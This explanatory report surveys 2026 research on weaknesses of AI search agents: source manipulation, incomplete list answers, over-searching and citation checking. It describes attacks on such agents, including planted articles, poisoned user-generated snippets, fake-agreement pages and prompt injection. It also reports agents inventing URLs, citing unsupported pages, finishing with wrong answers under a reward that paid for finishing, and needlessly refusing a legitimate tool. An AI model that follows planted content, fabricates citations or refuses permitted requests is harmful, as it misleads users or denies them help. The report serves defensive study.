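The simulator never gave the agents accurate evidence for the fact they needed, so their correct answers probably came from knowledge stored in the models' weights. The researchers checked this by removing the search tool. Without it, gpt-5-mini at medium effort correctly answered 65.5% of the HotpotQA questions and 2% of the BrowseComp-Plus questions, so the false documents had lowered its HotpotQA score by only a few points. This could mean that the model is good at resisting bad evidence, or that it had seen the answers in training. Either way, a high HotpotQA score is weak evidence that an agent searches well unless the builder also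 tests it without search.

### What the simulator leaves out

Unlike a real search engine, the simulator returns a single clean paragraph of about 100 words, so the agents never had to choose among several results or notice that two of them traced back to the same source. The open models were small, and the GPT models were the smaller versions of a 2025 family. The results show that some agents have these weaknesses, but not how common the weaknesses are in the best agents of late 2026.

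Many of the false documents also contained crude errors, such as calling Debussy a Baroque composer, that someone who knows a little about music would notice. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models adopt an outside error more often when it matches a wrong answer they already find plausible. The simulator's errors may rarely match such answers, so a false page with a believable date or name could mislead an agent more than these tests suggest.

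### When pages disagree

In the scenario where half the documents were accurate, agents faced conflicting evidence. The accurate documents tended to agree because they rested on the same evidence. Gemma generated the errors in each false document separately, so the false ones tended to contradict each other. An agent that searched several times could look for the version that kept appearing.

This works less well on the web, where many pages copy the same error from one another. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* also cites a finding that repetition can make a model prefer information from a source it trusts less over conflicting information from a source it trusts more.

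Before choosing between two pages, an agent should check whether they really conflict. The three counts in the Istanbul Convention example (seven, six and five states) differ only in scope and date, so all three can be right. An agent that chose the most common number would not learn why the counts differ.

If neither scope nor date explains the conflict, the agent can trace each version to its origin and give more weight to whoever keeps the original record or took the measurement. If the conflict remains, the answer should give both versions and their sources so the user can see the disagreement.

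### Pages written to mislead

Some people try to change the answers AI search gives by publishing content that AI systems will find, cite or repeat. Marketers call this generative engine optimization. Much of it is ordinary promotion, but the same methods can spread false claims. *GEOHunter* (2026), which maps a network that uses these methods, notes that the operators can publish on platforms that AI search already trusts, so they don't need their own websites.

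A false claim may spread even when its source admits it is fake. In 2024, a researcher posted two fake papers about an invented disease, one of which included the words "this entire paper is made up". Within weeks, according to ThePrint, Microsoft's Copilot called the disease "intriguing and relatively rare", and Perplexity gave a figure for how many people had it.

Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, measured how easily this can happen on current products. They invented a concept that appeared nowhere on the web, published articles about it through ordinary accounts on public platforms, and then asked ten AI search products about it every day. Eight of the ten, all but DeepSeek and Qwen, cited the articles within seven days.

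The researchers had planted distinctive phrases and numbers in the articles so that they could recognize them later. Once a product first cited an article on the invented concept, 62.9% of its later answers cited one, and 32.2% repeated a planted detail. The results were much weaker for an opinion topic that people had already discussed widely. Only three products cited those articles, and after they first did, 18.8% of their later answers cited one and 3.5% repeated a planted detail.

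An invented concept is the easiest case for a manipulator because the search engine has no competing pages to return. The difference between topics fits this explanation, although the topics also differed in other ways. Nine out of ten further invented topics also produced at least one citation or planted detail, so the effect was not limited to one topic.

The researchers deleted their articles after eleven days, but several products kept citing them. They also paid a marketing service $14 to promote an invented research method. The service published 13 posts within half an hour, and ByteDance's chatbot Doubao cited one of them within an hour of posting. The researchers made only one such purchase, so the result shows that such a service can work but not how often.

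### Adding a sentence to an existing page

A manipulator can also add text to a page that agents already use. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, studied sites where anyone can contribute, such as Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia. They ran 176 questions across 11 topic groups through three open research systems. These sites supplied 17–23% of the URLs the systems retrieved, and the same pages often came back for different questions on a topic.

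To avoid misleading real people, the researchers changed only the search results that the systems received. They added about 13 words promoting an invented product or business to the snippet for one page per topic. The chance that a report mentions the invention is then

P(mention) = P(page returned) × P(mention, if returned)

With Co-STORM, the page came back in 60.6% of runs, and 50.6% of the reports from those runs mentioned the invention, which is about 31% of all reports. The other two systems mentioned it in 22% and 37% of reports. The paper's abstract gives 38–51% as the range for citations in generated reports, but in the results table this range is for mentions in runs where the page came back.

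How often the systems mentioned something invented also depended on the topic. When the search returned the page, they mentioned an invented alternative to the roadside assistance company AAA in 45–100% of runs, but an invented cryptocurrency in only 0–30%. The researchers suggest that models may be more skeptical of unknown cryptocurrencies. In a separate test with 460 questions about medical supplements, Co-STORM's reports mentioned a nonexistent compound 10% of the time.

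All three systems used GPT-4o-mini, an old model by now. The researchers couldn't run the experiment on commercial products without putting false text on the live web, but they did compare the products' citations. Sites with user-generated content made up 12.1% of citations from Gemini Deep Research and 0.4% from OpenAI Deep Research. The products' exposure therefore differs widely, though an agent that rarely cites such pages may still read many of them.

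### From mention to recommendation

A report may cite or mention a page without endorsing it. Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, measured how often agents recommend what a manipulated page promotes. They tested 13 models on 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology, and replaced up to three of the ten search results with manipulated ones. Across all types of manipulation, the rate at which the manipulation succeeded ranged from 0.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash.

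| Type of manipulation | Average success, 13 models |
|---|---|
| Hidden instructions to the agent | 0.3% |
| Hidden false statements | 2.4% |
| A snippet that does not match its page | 1.2% |
| One page posing as an institution | 14.2% |
| Three different-looking sources that agree | 24.8% |
| A false authority and two pages that cite it | 37.2% |

The first row is an example of prompt injection, in which an attacker puts text in front of a model to make it follow the attacker's instructions instead of its user's. When the text is in a web page, the user never sees it and has done nothing wrong. The other rows contain no instructions. They change the evidence so that the agent reaches the conclusion the attacker wants.

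Hidden instructions almost always failed in this test, but it measured only whether an agent recommended a product or service. A prompt injection that tells an agent to send private data somewhere or run a command could do more damage, especially if the agent has the tools to do so. As described earlier, Claude's fetch tool can open only addresses already in the conversation, which limits what such an instruction could do.

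Fake agreement was much more effective. When the manipulated sources looked different from each other, the attack's success rate on Gemini 3 Flash rose from 39% with one source to 55% with two and 77% with three. Adding identical copies of one source made almost no difference. Together with *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, these results suggest that some models discount verbatim repetition but can't tell different-looking pages from independent ones.

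Even when the false authority and its two citing pages did not result in a recommendation, 15.0% of answers moved noticeably toward the attacker's claim. Asking the same model to review its answer may not help much. On questions about consumer technology, models rated their own manipulated answers as far more credible than an outside judge did (0.61 against 0.30, on a scale from 0 to 1).

### Defenses and their side effects

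Chen, Ren and colleagues added instructions telling agents to examine their sources, cross-check claims and look out for injected instructions. The attacks' success rate fell from 31.4% to 24.6% on Gemini 3 Flash, from 20.1% to 12.9% on DeepSeek-V4-Flash and from 17.4% to 6.1% on MiniMax-M2.7. The added instructions take little effort to write, but many attacks still succeeded.

Zhang and colleagues tried to filter out unnatural text automatically by measuring how predictable the words are to a language model. This failed because the planted text was slightly more fluent than ordinary posts, so the filter would have discarded more genuine posts than planted ones. Comparing finished reports also failed, because the manipulation changed only a sentence or two. A manipulated report was more similar to the clean report on the same question than clean reports on related questions were to each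 other.

A builder can also try to detect pages written for AI search. *GEO-Flag* (2026) introduces a detector and a test set of 3,200 pages. But a page optimized for AI search can still be true, so blocking every flagged page would also remove accurate sources.

Too much suspicion can also make an agent useless. Chen, Ren and colleagues asked models which add-on to install for OpenClaw, a real program for running AI agents. With unmanipulated search results, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly rejected OpenClaw or its add-ons in 8 of 10 cases and gave no useful answer in any of them, while GPT-5.4-mini gave sensible answers in all 10. When the researchers added three fake sources recommending a nonexistent add-on, Claude correctly refused in every case and GPT-5.4-mini supplied the installation command in every case. Ten cases are too few for precise rates, but they show why a builder needs to test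 on clean pages as well as manipulated ones.

### A procedure for checking sources

The following steps go from those needing the fewest extra searches and model calls to those needing the most. These counts are a proxy for time, because the studies above did not time the steps.

1. Open the page. This costs one fetch and the tokens needed to read it. In *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026), 6.4% of answers based only on snippets were out of date, compared with 1.3% of answers that cited an opened page. The agents chose when to open pages, so opening them may not explain the whole difference. Some good pages will fail to load, and the agent should record these as unread instead of treating them as unreliable.

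2. Compare the page with the question. The agent checks the date, place, group and exact relation, which takes no extra search. Too strict a match throws away useful pages, such as the list of seven states in the Istanbul Convention example.

3. Find out who could have written the text. A comment on a forum can point the agent to a fact without being enough to establish it. Having a model screen every snippet from user-generated sites would add 7–11% to the number of model calls, Zhang and colleagues calculate, and screening every page would add 33–61%. They did not measure how many manipulated pages such screening would catch or how many good ones it would reject. Blocking these sites altogether is cheaper, but it removed 16.7% of the addresses Co-STORM retrieved, including honest advice from users. The average quality score of its reports fell only slightly, from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5,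 though the researchers warn that the score isn't very sensitive to the choice of sources.

4. Group pages by origin. Shared quotations, unusual figures, a named news agency or a link to the same release all suggest a common source. Tracing a group usually takes at least one more search or fetch. The agent then counts the group once and keeps any additional facts. The risk is that it merges reporters who did their own work. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) cites a study in which statements about where documents came from also weakened the effect of distinct documents, by 0.04–0.12 in log-odds. This lowers the odds by about 4–11%.

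5. For each claim that the answer depends on, look for the original record or a second origin. This may take several searches. A strict rule of two origins would have kept out many of the manipulated claims described above, but it would also reject true news that only one reporter has so far and facts that only one office records. No study here measured how often that happens.

6. State what remains uncertain. If the sources still conflict, or if the only support comes from a group with one doubtful origin, the agent should explain this or abstain. This step needs no further search, but an agent that uses it too readily will turn away users whose questions have good answers. Running the procedure on questions with known, reliable pages gives the builder a rate of wrong rejections to set against the number of manipulated pages it stops.

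A builder can have the agent apply the first two steps to every page it uses, and trace a claim and look for a second origin only when a mistake would be serious. Opening one page from a good reference work is usually enough to confirm a composer's date of birth. The agent should go through all six steps before recommending a medical supplement that appears only in forum posts and on its seller's website.

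## Covering every part of the question before stopping

Users often ask for a list or a table. For example, they might want the submission deadline for every track of ICSE 2002, a software engineering conference. The agent has to find all the tracks, match each deadline to its track and work out when the list is complete.

When a question has a single answer, the agent can stop once it finds a candidate that meets every condition. If the question asks for a list, the items found so far don't show whether any are missing. For example, an agent asked for the deadline of every track at a conference might find seven correct deadlines and stop, even though there is an eighth track. It might also find every deadline but match some of them to the wrong tracks.

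### Finishing more often than succeeding

*When Web Agents Finish but Still Fail* (2026), by researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, describes Parallel WebBench, a test set they built for such questions. Each of its 1,679 records has a starting address, a question, a checked answer and the pages that lead to it. People verified 350 records by hand. The other 1,329 came from older question sets, and an automated pipeline confirmed that the answers were still on the live web and that each page linked to the next.

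The team held back 150 questions for testing, 50 verified by people and 100 synthetic questions from the pipeline. They then used reinforcement learning to train WebExplorer-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. In this method, a formula scores the model's attempts, and training makes the better ones more likely. The team trained three versions, each on about 300 questions with a different mix of human-verified and synthetic ones.

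In the table, "finished" is the share of runs that ended in a readable final answer. F1, explained below, gives partial credit. Each agent had up to 16 rounds of tool use and a context of 16,000 tokens.

| Agent | Finished | Fully correct | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50.7% | 22.0% | 0.25 |
| Human-verified questions only | 88.7% | 31.3% | 0.44 |
| Half synthetic | 91.3% | 30.7% | 0.44 |
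| Two-thirds synthetic | 96.0% | 33.3% | 0.45 |

Training nearly doubled the completion rate but raised the share of questions answered fully correctly by only half. Of the finished answers, 43% were fully correct before training, compared with 35% for the agent trained mostly on synthetic questions. The extra answers were probably to harder questions, but a user who sees only a finished answer has less reason to trust it than before training.

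The gap was widest on the human-verified questions, where this agent finished 92.0% of its runs and got 14.0% fully right. Quadrupling its context to 64,000 tokens raised the share of runs it finished on the whole test to 99.3% but lowered the share it got fully right to 32.0%. The trained agents typically stopped after seven or eight of their 16 rounds, so most still had rounds left.

An LLM judge, GPT-4.1-mini, graded the answers. It agreed with people on whether an answer was fully correct in 48 of 50 cases.

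### Scoring a partial list

Suppose the correct list has seven items, and an agent finds two of them and adds no false ones. Then

recall = 2 / 7 ≈ 0.29

precision = 2 / 2 = 1

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) ≈ 0.44

Recall is the share of the correct items that the agent found, and precision is the share of its items that are correct. A reader who checks both items will find no mistake, because the mistake is in what the answer leaves out. The completion rate hides it too:

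| Answer | Finished | Recall | Precision | F1 | Fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two of the seven items | Yes | 0.29 | 1 | 0.44 | No |
| All seven, plus seven false ones | Yes | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | No |
| All seven and nothing else | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |

An average F1 can also mislead. The best trained agent's average of 0.45 is close to the score for finding two items out of seven, but 20% of its answers scored at least 0.95 and 27% scored zero. The trained agents also added many false items, with an average precision of only 0.41–0.44 and an average recall of 0.51–0.53.

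### Loops, early stops and lost facts

The Wisconsin team looked through the traces for three kinds of failure and wrote a detector for each.

In a search loop, the agent keeps sending nearly the same query until it hits its limit or answers from what it had found before the loop. The loop starts when a page states the needed fact in different words from the question. The detector flags five or more searches in a row that return nothing new and in which every pair of queries shares at least three content words.

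One question asked which editorial roles H. V. Jagadish and Gerald Weber held at the "VLDB journal", a database publication, in each year from 2010 to 2015. One agent retrieved a page in round 3, then spent rounds 7 to 12 on variants of "VLDB journal editorial board 2010-2015" that returned the same page. Another agent found that Jagadish was the founding editor-in-chief of PVLDB and Weber its information director, yet reported finding nothing for any of the six years. The paper counts this as an error, but PVLDB and The VLDB Journal are separate publications, so the agent had some reason not to give those roles as the answer. A better answer would have given the PVLDB roles and explained the difference between the two publications.

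An agent stops early if it answers before using half its rounds and its recall is below 0.6. (The paper's detector also requires a high training reward, which a builder can ignore.) Questions whose answers have four or more items on different pages trigger this failure. One agent, asked for every Angry Birds animated series released between 2022 and 2024, answered after five of its 16 rounds and gave two of the seven correct items.

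In the third failure, which the paper calls synthesis collapse, the agent loses or merges facts it has already found. The detector flags a run that retrieved at least 80% of the relevant facts but scored below 0.6 on F1, because the answer repeats one value or contains "not found" where the trace has the facts. A table with several rows triggers this failure when a default value or "not found" is an acceptable entry.

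On the ICSE question, for example, the agent found deadlines of September 18, 2001 for panels, September 25 for technical papers, October 21 for workshops and tutorials, and January 6, 2002 for the doctoral symposium, but it answered October 21 for all eight tracks. This agent had the larger context, so it probably didn't fail for lack of room.

The next table gives the rates as shares of imperfect runs (those without a fully correct answer), not of all 150. A run can show more than one failure.

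| Agent | Imperfect runs | Search loop | Early stop | Lost or merged facts | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 117 | 31% | 14% | 7% | 46% |
| Human-verified questions only | 103 | 41% | 33% | 19% | 75% |
| Half synthetic | 104 | 41% | 28% | 22% | 79% |
| Two-thirds synthetic | 100 | 25% | 39% | 18% | 71% |

The shrinking number of imperfect runs accounts for only part of the rise after training. The number of early stops also increased, from 16 of the 150 runs before training to 39 for the agent trained mostly on synthetic questions.

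The early-stop rates also depend on the round limit. With a limit of eight, the detector flagged only 10% of this agent's imperfect runs, because a six-round run uses most of an eight-round limit but less than half of a 16-round limit. Early-stop rates are therefore comparable only between runs with the same limit.

The paper's account of search loops is also flawed. It reports no loops on synthetic questions but 43 in total for the agent trained on half synthetic data, which had only 42 imperfect runs on human-verified questions.

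### How the training reward paid for finishing

During training, the model made six attempts at each question, and attempts that beat their group's average became more likely. The formula for scoring an attempt was

reward = correctness + 0.3 × format + 0.5 × process

Each term is at most 1, so a perfect attempt earns 1.8. The correctness term allows partial credit, the format term scores the structure of the output, and the process term rewards productive tool use.

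By this formula, the Angry Birds answer, which had two of the seven items, scored 0.78 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1.58, or 88% of the maximum. Correctness was as high as 0.78 probably because the question also asked for a conference's theme, and because the scorer gives partial credit when a missing title shares words with one in the answer. Another agent, asked about the reward structure of the game Illuvium, got nothing right and still scored 0.8, more than it would have scored by giving no answer. So even when all six attempts at a hard question are wrong, the formula can give higher scores to the ones that finish.

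The researchers suggest, but did not test, cutting the reward weights for format and process to 0.1 or less and rewarding process only when some of the answer is correct. Rewarding only perfect answers would remove the incentive to finish with a bad answer, but only 6.5% of the 1,456 samples in their logs earned any credit under exact matching, which leaves the model little to learn from.

### Searching past the point of use

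Agents can also search for too long. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) define over-searching as continuing to search when it adds cost but no longer improves the results. They assembled 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable, such as "How many eggs do tigers lay?" The correct response to these unanswerable questions is to abstain or point out the problem.

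They measured how many tokens each correct response took, counting a token read as a quarter of a token written and each search as 500 tokens. The table shows what happened as they raised the search limit for o4-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025.

| Search limit | Correct responses | Cost per correct response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.4% | 722 |
| 1 | 59.9% | 3,527 |
| 3 | 60.9% | 4,661 |
| 7 | 60.7% | 6,510 |
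| 19 | 60.1% | 9,120 |

The overall figures combine two opposite trends. On answerable questions, accuracy rose sharply with the first search and leveled off at around seven searches. On unanswerable questions, correct abstentions fell from 52.3% with no search to 46.3% at the highest search limit.

One reason models answer unanswerable questions is that web pages rarely say that something is unknown. Only 13–22% of the documents they retrieved for such questions suggested that there was no answer. Models abstained at least 89% of the time when they found only documents of this kind, but less than 20% of the time when they found only documents that seemed to support an answer. Telling six models that they could abstain raised their average rate of correct abstention from 50.2% to 60.2%, while answer accuracy fell by 1.5 points.

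More searching can also turn a right answer into a wrong one and reduce citation support. *When Should Multi-Round RAG Stop?* (2026) checked what the Search-R1 agent would have answered at each point in its runs on 200 questions. The agent made 143 of its 523 searches when it could already answer correctly. On 60 questions the extra searches were merely wasted, but on ten the agent ended with a wrong answer after having a correct one.

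The agent answered 46.5% of questions correctly when it chose when to stop, and a fixed budget of four searches raised this only to 47.0%. Stopping at the best moment for each question would have given 51.5%, but finding that moment required knowing the correct answers.

All these questions have short answers and need few searches, so a limit that suits them would be far too low for a table with hundreds of cells.

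### Stronger models on long tables

*WideSearch* (Wong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on filling in 200 tables, half in English and half in Chinese. One table lists every concert Taylor Swift gave on tour between 2010 and May 2025 and has 533 rows. People took 2.3 hours per table on average and consulted 44 pages. The best system of 2025 got 5.1% of the tables completely right, while people working alone got 20% of a sample completely right.

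Newer models do much better. OpenRouter's *WideSearch* (2026), a page of benchmark results, shows that in August 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol reached an F1 of 84.0% for individual cells and got 21 of 100 tables completely right. The model had at most 25 search turns and saw only excerpts from the results, so an agent that opens pages might score higher.

An agent can score high on cells and low on tables because one wrong cell makes the whole table count as wrong. The English tables have 939 cells on average. If each cell independently had a 99.9% chance of being right, an agent would get every cell right in a table of that size only 39% of the time. Real errors tend to cluster, so this is only a rough guide.

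More searching helped a little. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 79.8% on cells and completed 13 tables with one search turn, compared with 81.4% and 18 tables with five. Going from one turn to 25 raised the cost per question from $0.26 to $0.83. With OpenAI's own search engine, the number of complete tables was 17 at five turns and 16 at 25, and differences this small could be due to chance.

Agents still return partial lists. In one OpenRouter run with a single search turn, the agent had to list the abortion clinics near an address in Fresno, California, and found three of six. It filled 15 of the table's 30 cells, 14 of them correctly. Its F1 was 2 × 14 / (15 + 30) = 62.2%, which is fairly high for an answer that missed half the clinics.

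*Ko-WideSearch* (Jeong, 2026) shows more clearly where strong models fail. The test has 228 tables on Korean topics. One, for example, lists the elected head of each province in two successive elections, with each winner's party, age and vote share. GPT-5.5 scored 92.8% on finding the right set of rows but only 53.7% on rows with every cell correct, and 19.3% of its tables were perfect. Claude Opus 4.7 had a substantially wrong set of rows in 18% of tables. In another 66%, it had essentially the right rows but at least one wrong cell.

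The strongest models thus seem to stop early much less often than the 8-billion-parameter agents did, and mostly fail to fill in the cells correctly. Jeong did not separate values an agent never found from those it found and then lost, so the results don't show how often agents lose facts while writing. An automated pipeline built the reference tables and people checked only a sample, so some cells marked wrong may be right.

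Heavy searching did not fix the cells. Qwen3.6-35B made 66 tool calls per table and got 16.2% on complete rows, while GPT-5.5 made 33.

### A coverage table and a stopping rule

A coverage table lists everything the answer needs and records the evidence for each part. *Table-as-Search* (2026) treats a long search as filling in such a table, but using a table does not guarantee better results. In tests reported in *SearchOS-V1* (2026), which introduces a competing system, Table-as-Search scored 57.1 for row precision on WideSearch, compared with 58.0 for a plain ReAct agent. On list questions from another benchmark, it scored 54.2, compared with 67.1 for the ReAct agent.

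Checking the evidence for each part of the question has better support. In *HALT*, Roh and Han (2026) had a model list the facts a question requires. After each search, a small verifier compared each fact with the retrieved text, and the agent stopped only when every fact had a match. For a 3-billion-parameter agent that usually ran to its limit, this shortened searches by 17–18% on two test sets and 2% on a third, with little change in accuracy.

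The same rule lengthened the searches of a 7-billion-parameter agent that tended to stop too soon. Its accuracy rose by 2.8 to 7.1 points, depending on the test set. In one comparison, stopping once every fact had a match was slightly more accurate than searching to the limit (32.3% correct against 31.1%).

These tests used small models and mostly small pools of documents that contained the answer. When Roh and Han switched to all of Wikipedia, the agent found a match for every fact on 6.4% of questions, down from 67.6%. So on the open web, the rule needs a search limit and a way to record failure.

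For the ICSE question, a coverage table might look like this partway through a run. The dates come from the trace described above, and the rest is invented.

| Required field | Value | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full list of tracks | Eight tracks | Conference home page | Supported |
| Technical papers | September 25, 2001 | Quotation from the call for papers | Supported |
| Panels | September 18, 2001 | Quotation from the panels page | Supported |
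| Tutorials | | | Open |
| Posters | | Three queries and two pages, no date | Not found |

The agent writes the table before its first search and adds rows as it discovers items. It needs evidence that the list of rows is complete, preferably an official list or a count, because a table can have every row filled and still be missing items. Each value needs a URL and a quotation showing that it belongs in its row. A builder can also assign different rows to different subagents.

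Each new query should target a field that is still open. If two similar queries return nothing new, the agent rereads its earlier results to see whether they already state the fact in other words, then changes the query or the source. This is meant to break loops like the one about the VLDB journal.

"Not found" means that the agent searched for an item without finding it, and the table records where it searched. The agent needs a different label for an item that, according to a source, doesn't exist. In the Fresno run, the answer gave one clinic's Saturday hours as "Not available", which could mean that the clinic was closed on Saturdays or that the agent hadn't found its hours.

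The agent stops in either of two cases:

- every field, including the full list, is supported, not found or confirmed not to exist
- the search budget runs out, in which case every open field becomes "not found"

A reasonable starting point is to mark a field as not found after three differently worded queries and one attempt to open the page most likely to have the answer. No study in this report tested these limits, so builders should adjust them by testing on questions with known answers, and allow more attempts when a missing item would do serious harm.

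The agent then writes the answer from the table, and a simple program can compare the two cell by cell. For the ICSE question, the program would flag October 21 in the row for technical papers, because the table lists September 25. For the Angry Birds question, the full list would still lack evidence after five rounds, so the agent would keep searching. If it ran out of budget, it would name the series it had found and say that there may be others.

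## Checking that citations exist and support the claim

A coverage table links each value to a URL and a quotation. Most finished answers show only the URL, so a reader has to open the page and look for the claim. In spring 2026, one of Google's AI Overviews (the AI-written summaries above some search results) described Artemis II as a crewed mission that orbits the Moon. Its links worked and led to pages about the mission, but according to those pages, the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit.

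A citation can fail in several ways, and it is easiest to check for them in this order:

1. Does the address open?
2. If it doesn't open, did it ever exist?
3. Is the page about the subject of the claim?
4. Does the page state the claim?

A program can answer the first two questions with a web request and a lookup in an archive. A person or an LLM judge has to read the page to answer the other two. An address that no longer opens but has an archived copy is stale, and the checker can read the copy. An address that doesn't open and has no record of ever existing counts as hallucinated. The Artemis citation fails only the last check, which takes the most work.

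### Addresses that don't open

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested more than 200,000 URLs. When a URL didn't open, they checked for a saved copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. Across ten models, 5–18% of the URLs didn't open and 3–13% were hallucinated.

The hallucination rates come from reports that the ten models wrote for DeepResearch Bench. The paper lists 23,269 URLs for those models, far fewer than 200,000. Another 168,021 URLs come from tests on ExpertQA, a set of questions written by experts in 32 fields. For these, the researchers report only the share that failed to open (8.2%). They took these URLs from the search tools' records instead of the written answers, so this figure mostly measures how often search tools return dead links.

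The table gives the results for five of the ten models, all from 2024 or 2025.

| System | URLs | Did not open | Hallucinated | Stale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 7.8% | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% | 5.2% |

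Overall, the two deep research agents hallucinated 10.7% of their URLs, compared with 4.8% for the eight models with simpler search. But Gemini's agent supplied almost three-quarters of the deep research URLs. OpenAI's agent hallucinated 3.5%, which was below the average for simpler search and lower than the rate for any of OpenAI's four search models. The gap therefore comes from Gemini's agent, and these data don't show that deep research agents in general hallucinate more URLs. Rao and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's agent may cite only URLs it has visited, but they could not see how it works.

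### Are these rates lower bounds?

Rao and colleagues describe their hallucination rates as conservative lower bounds, and some errors do make the rates too low. Many websites redirect wrong addresses to the home page, so an invented address can seem to work. The researchers also did not count addresses that returned a "forbidden" error, which usually means the site blocks automated visitors. An invented address on such a site looks the same as a real one.

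Other errors make the rates too high. A real page that disappeared before the archive saved it counts as hallucinated. The researchers acknowledge this in a footnote, but it weakens their case for a lower bound. They also counted timeouts, failed connections and "too many requests" errors as failures. When they opened a sample of such addresses from ExpertQA in a real browser, 99% of those with "too many requests" errors and 52% of those with failed connections were not dead.

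A short calculation shows how much the archive's gaps could matter. Let S be the share of cited addresses that lead to real pages that have since disappeared, and let c be the share of such pages that the archive has saved. Then

measured stale rate = c × S

measured hallucination rate = true hallucination rate + (1 − c) × S

For OpenAI Deep Research, 10.1% of addresses did not open and 6.6% were stale. If the archive had saved 65% of the dead pages (6.6 / 10.1), all the dead addresses could have been real, which would make the true hallucination rate zero. The same would be true of Gemini Deep Research if the archive had saved only 28%. GPT-4o had no stale addresses, so gaps in the archive could explain its 8.8% hallucination rate only if the archive had saved none of the pages. The high rates are therefore better evidence of invented addresses than the low ones, but all the rates are estimates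 that could be too high or too low.

Amani and colleagues found lower rates in September 2026. About 1–2% of the URLs that ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek cited in the donated conversations were hallucinated, and Grok's rate was 0.3%. Their results also suggest that the archive misses many pages. Of the ChatGPT citations that came from its own search results, 2.00% counted as hallucinated, compared with 0.97% of its other citations. Pages returned by a search engine very likely existed, so most of those 2.00% were probably real pages the archive had missed.

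The archive had saved 45% of ChatGPT's cited search results that no longer existed, which gives a rough value for c. Using that value would reduce OpenAI Deep Research's hallucination rate to zero and Gemini's from 13.3% to about 7%. The two studies covered different pages at different times, so the correction only roughly indicates the size of the problem.

Several differences could explain why one study found 1–2% and the other 3–13%:

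- Amani and colleagues checked the archive only when a site reported that the page was not found or gone. They put timeouts, blocked pages and server errors in a separate "unknown" group, which held 8–10% of the URLs.
- Their data come from everyday conversations, in which an answer typically had a handful of citations. Gemini Deep Research gave 113 URLs per report.
- About 95% of the URLs that ChatGPT cited came from its search results. Rao and colleagues took theirs from the text of the reports, where a model may have written the address itself.

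The lower range is the better starting estimate for an ordinary chatbot answer in late 2026. Builders should measure the rate directly for long reports from systems that write their own URLs.

### A tool that checks addresses

Rao and colleagues also released urlhealth, an 83-line program that runs the first two checks. It sorts addresses into live, dead with an archived copy, likely hallucinated, and unknown. They gave it to three models, which answered 435 ExpertQA questions and could check and replace their citations before finishing. The share of addresses that did not open fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

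These figures may overstate the improvement. In the main ExpertQA test, the search records for GPT-5.1 contained 46 addresses per question, while its checked answers had 11. If the "before" rates come from those records, some of the drop occurred because the model cited only part of what it had found. The paper's results table puts 2.4% of GPT-5.1's addresses in the two dead groups, possibly because the table includes addresses that the model proposed and later dropped. Another 10–20% of each model's addresses were unknown.

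How much the tool helps also depends on the model using it. In an earlier trial, the small model gpt-5-nano called the tool but kept proposing addresses that the tool had flagged. After up to 14 rounds of corrections, 7.5% of the model's addresses still did not work. A builder can avoid this by having ordinary software remove or replace the flagged addresses.

### How a real page ends up beside a false claim

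An agent can retrieve a real page and cite its correct address for a claim the page doesn't support.

A model may write a claim from its parametric knowledge and then cite a page on the same topic that it did not use. Rao and colleagues cite a finding that up to 57% of citations in systems that retrieve documents were of this kind, though such citations may still be correct.

An agent with twenty pages in its context can also take a figure from one page and cite another. A reader who opens the cited page won't find the figure, even though the agent had a good source for it.

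Sometimes the agent has read only part of the page. Chaganti (2026), in *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, tested this with a small open model (4 billion parameters) that wrote cited summaries of research papers. When the model saw the first 400 characters of each retrieved source, the cited source supported 45% of its cited claims. With 1,500 characters, support rose to 58%. Support also rose, from 37% to 58%, when Chaganti gave the model the correct papers instead of letting it search for them. The study tested only one model, and even the longer extracts had only about 250 words, so the effect of showing more text may be smaller in agents that read whole pages.

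Errors also arise when agents rewrite each other's notes. Suppose one subagent reports that 30% of patients improved in a trial and cites page A, while another reports 34% in a second trial and cites page B. The orchestrator writes that about a third of patients improved in both trials and cites only page A. The sentence is accurate, but page A supports only half of it. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, call this an insufficient citation and distinguish it from three other errors:

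- The agent writes something that its input does not support.
- It relies on a part of its input that had no citation.
- It uses cited input but leaves the citation out.

In the three open systems tested, components that summarized a single page made errors in 1–15% of sentences, while all other agents made errors in 17–93%.

### Working links and unsupported claims

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) measured how often citations pass each check. Fourteen models wrote cited reports, and a program extracted each sentence with its citations and tested whether each link worked. An LLM judge decided whether the page was relevant and whether it supported the facts in the sentence.

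| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
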